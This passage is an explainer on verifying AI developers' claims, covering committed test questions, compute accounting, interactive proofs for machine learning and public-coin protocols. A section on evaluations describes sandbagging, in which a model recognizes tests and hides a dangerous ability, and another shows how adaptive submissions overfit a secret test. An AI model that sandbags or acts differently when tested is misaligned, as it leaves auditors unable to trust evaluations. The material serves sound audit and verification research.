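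The publisher can also look for evidence in the model itself. Before releasing the book, the publisher commits to 1,000 similar sentences and lets a beacon pick one to print. After the developer has frozen the weights, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the developer never used the book, the printed sentence ranks first with a probability of 1/1,000. The publisher has to keep the other 999 sentences secret only until the weights are frozen. If the printed sentence ranks first, that is good evidence that the developer used the book. A lower rank doesn't rule this out, since models don't memorize every sentence they are trained on.

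Harack and colleagues describe three ways to make negative claims easier to check: starting from what the other side has declared, searching separately for omissions, and using the fact that some resources are limited. The more computing power the declared work accounts for, the less remains for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting.

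Suppose a data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month. Its log accounts for 97% of them, and the auditor reruns 299 random chip-hours from the log without finding a false one. The auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the logged hours are false. Together with the unlogged 3%, this leaves at most about 286,000 chip-hours for undeclared work. If each chip performs 4·10^14 operations a second, those hours allow about 4·10^23 operations, or 4% of a training run of 10^25. A developer could still complete such a run by combining the leftover hours of 25 similar data centers.

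The calculation covers only chips the auditor knows about, and Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make it misleading. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips and their supply chain than search for secret data centers. Inspectors also have to keep their choice of sites secret until they arrive, because a developer can move or erase a hidden run that it never committed to.

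### Testing what a model can do

An auditor can test an ability with questions that become public after the test:

1. The developer commits to the final weights and everything else that affects the answers, such as the standing instructions and the tools the model may use.
2. The auditor commits to a large pool of questions with a Merkle root.
3. A beacon value picks the questions.
4. The model answers them, and the auditor publishes the questions and the answers.

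Because of its commitment, the auditor can't choose questions that favor or hurt the developer. The questions must be new to the developer when it freezes the weights, but they can be made public afterward, because the developer can no longer train the model on them. The model must not have web access during the test, or it could look the questions up. The same questions are also a fair test for any other model whose developer committed to it before they became public, but not for later models.

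Many auditors would prefer to reuse one secret set of questions for years, which spreads the cost and gives every model the same test. But a developer that runs the test on its own servers sees the questions the first time. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, and help show that the tested model is the one in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

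Even if nobody leaks a question, the scores reveal information about a secret test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the auditor reports every score. A developer submits many models, each of which gives a fixed, random answer to each question. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of those below 50% and builds a new model that answers by majority vote of them all.

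| Random models submitted | Score on the secret test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 50% |
| 100 | about 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 79% | 50% |

The final model has learned only which guesses happened to match this test. The attack works because the developer designs the last submission after seeing the earlier scores.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives the general relationship between the number of questions asked about a dataset and the number of samples needed to answer them. If an analyst chooses each of k questions after seeing the earlier answers, the number of samples the best methods need grows roughly with √k. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, it grows only with log k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k (base 2) is about 20, although the actual sample sizes also depend on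 the accuracy required. One test set can therefore support many more evaluations if all developers must freeze their models before the auditor publishes any scores.

### Where new questions fail

A random draw doesn't help if the developer can prepare for the whole pool. With 500 published questions, it can train on all of them, whichever 50 the beacon picks. A partly guessable pool also inflates the score. If the developer has prepared for 60% of the questions and its model can solve 30% of the rest, the model scores 72% on average. The auditor needs either a pool too large and varied to memorize or people who write new questions after the commitment. New questions may be harder or easier than the previous ones, so the auditor should also test some older frozen models on them.

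Writing new questions for every model can be too expensive. If an expert charges $2,000 per question, a 300-question test costs $600,000. The auditor could divide the questions into six batches of 50 and publish each batch after using it, but a score of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 on all 300. An auditor who needs the smaller margin has to reuse the questions and keep them secret between tests.

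Even a model that has never seen the questions may detect that they look like a test and answer differently than it would in normal use. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on purpose, among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor has to hide which requests are tests, for example by mixing them with ordinary ones. The auditor can reveal which were tests once the model has answered, since the answers are then fixed. Suppose a model has the ability and shows it whenever it doesn't recognize a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the probability that it hides the ability in all 100 of 100 independent tests is about 1 in 38,000. If it recognizes 99.9% of them, the probability is about 90%. The auditor usually doesn't know this recognition rate, so 100 tests that fail to reveal an ability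 are weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Is the model as good as it could be?

A test score doesn't show whether a developer trained its model well. A model that makes 15% errors may be excellent if the problem is hard, or poor if another model would make only 2%. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how a buyer can check this without repeating the training. The buyer, who is the verifier, should accept a model only if

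```
model's error ≤ lowest error of any model in the class + ε
```

The class is the set of models being considered, and ε is the largest shortfall the buyer will accept. A proof that the seller ran its training program correctly doesn't establish that the model's shortfall is within ε, because the seller may have used poor data or the program may have worked badly.

The verifier has its own source of random examples with correct answers, such as its customers' cases, and can easily estimate the model's error from them. About 740 examples give an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the model is. Finding the lowest error in the class is harder, because the verifier would have to compare the model with every alternative.

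The seller can help by proving that no model in the class does much better. Suppose the class consists of medical tests that classify a patient as sick if a blood value is above some cutoff. The seller points out that 10% of all patients are sick with values below 3, and another 10% are healthy with values above 5. Any cutoff misclassifies everyone in at least one of these groups, so every cutoff has an error of at least 10%. The verifier only has to check the two percentages with its own examples.

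The seller must not have seen the examples before it names the two groups. If it had, it could choose groups that have the right percentages among those examples but not among patients in general. Once the seller has named the groups, the verifier can publish the examples without weakening the check, provided this doesn't violate the patients' privacy.

For models that combine d separate cutoffs, learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, while this kind of verification takes roughly √d. Its guarantee is weaker, because it only limits the accepted model's error to twice the lowest possible error, plus ε. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) reports that the verifier can't in general use fewer than about √d examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues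 show that for some classes, verifying takes about as many examples as learning. They leave to future work protocols for the models most people use in practice.

### Hidden answers or published answers

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way for the verifier to find fewer labels, the correct answers for training examples, itself. The verifier asks the prover to label many examples and hides among them a few whose answers it already knows, like ringers. If the prover gets those right, the verifier trains its own model on the whole set. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, 148 known answers are enough, even if the full set has 100,000 examples. If more than 2.5% of the labels are wrong, the verifier notices at least 97.5% of the time.

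A second version needs no hidden examples. A public random source supplies the examples, and the prover publishes its labels for all of them. The verifier then picks 148 at random and checks their labels. This takes as many checks as the version with hidden examples, but the verifier must be able to get the correct answer for any example it picks, perhaps by asking an expert. With hidden examples, it can use whatever labeled examples it already has.

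### What public coins cost

In *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties*, Herman (2024) found a larger overhead for claims about distributions, such as how many different values occur or how evenly they are spread. In an earlier protocol with secret coins, the verifier sends a list in which about half the values come from the distribution and the others are random. It catches false replies by hiding which are which.

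In Herman's protocol, the verifier sends only random values, and the prover states how often each one occurs. The verifier then draws its own samples, groups values with similar stated frequencies, and runs two tests on each group. Suppose the prover claims that two values each occur 2% of the time, but the real frequencies are 1% and 3%. The first test passes because it checks only the average, which is correct. The second test counts how often the same value turns up in two separate samples. For any pair of draws, one from each sample, the probability of a match is 0.01² + 0.03² = 0.10%, compared with 0.08% if the claim were true. With enough samples, the verifier can detect the difference.

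The table shows how the number of samples grows with N, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

| Method | Growth | For a million possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Secret coins | √N | 1,000 |
| Public coins | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No prover | N/log N | 72,000 |

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion doesn't apply here because it assumes both parties know the whole input. Herman writes that no general conversion is known for distributions, though a better public-coin protocol may still exist. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) gives a conversion for some one-round protocols that satisfy a strict form of differential privacy, which limits how much any single sample can affect what others see.

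Ngo and Kim use public coins to certify learning. The learner publishes its model with a list of every statistical query that its training method made to the data, and the answers. A user reruns the method with these answers, then checks all the answers at once against a small sample of its own data. An accepted model is valid for the user's data even if the learner's data came from a different source. This saves data but not computation, so it wouldn't greatly reduce the work of checking frontier training.

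If the method uses random numbers, a hash can supply them, but Ngo and Kim's efficient certificates cover only methods that need fresh random numbers a few times. The method must also work when the prover knows these numbers. Suppose it adds up 100 answers, giving each a random plus or minus sign, and accepts an error of 0.01 in each. A prover that knows the signs can choose errors that add up instead of cancelling, for a total error of 1. Without knowing the signs, it would typically reach only about 0.1. Such a method needs random numbers that stay hidden until the prover has answered.

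### Confidential models and public coins

Public challenges don't require the developer to publish its weights or data. Outsiders can learn from the audit seed which segments the auditor will check, but not what those segments contain. The developer can still limit what the auditor sees, for example with zero-knowledge proofs.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a case where the developer also needs private random numbers. Some training methods add random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The developer shouldn't be able to choose the noise, but publishing it could undo the protection. In the paper's protocols, the verifier's random bits can come from a public source such as NIST's beacon, and the developer uses them to produce private random numbers that others can verify.

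One way to do this is a coin toss that combines a number from the developer with one from the beacon, where the developer never reveals its own number. This prevents outsiders from computing the noise and the developer from choosing it. The developer then has to prove that it used the combined number without revealing that number.
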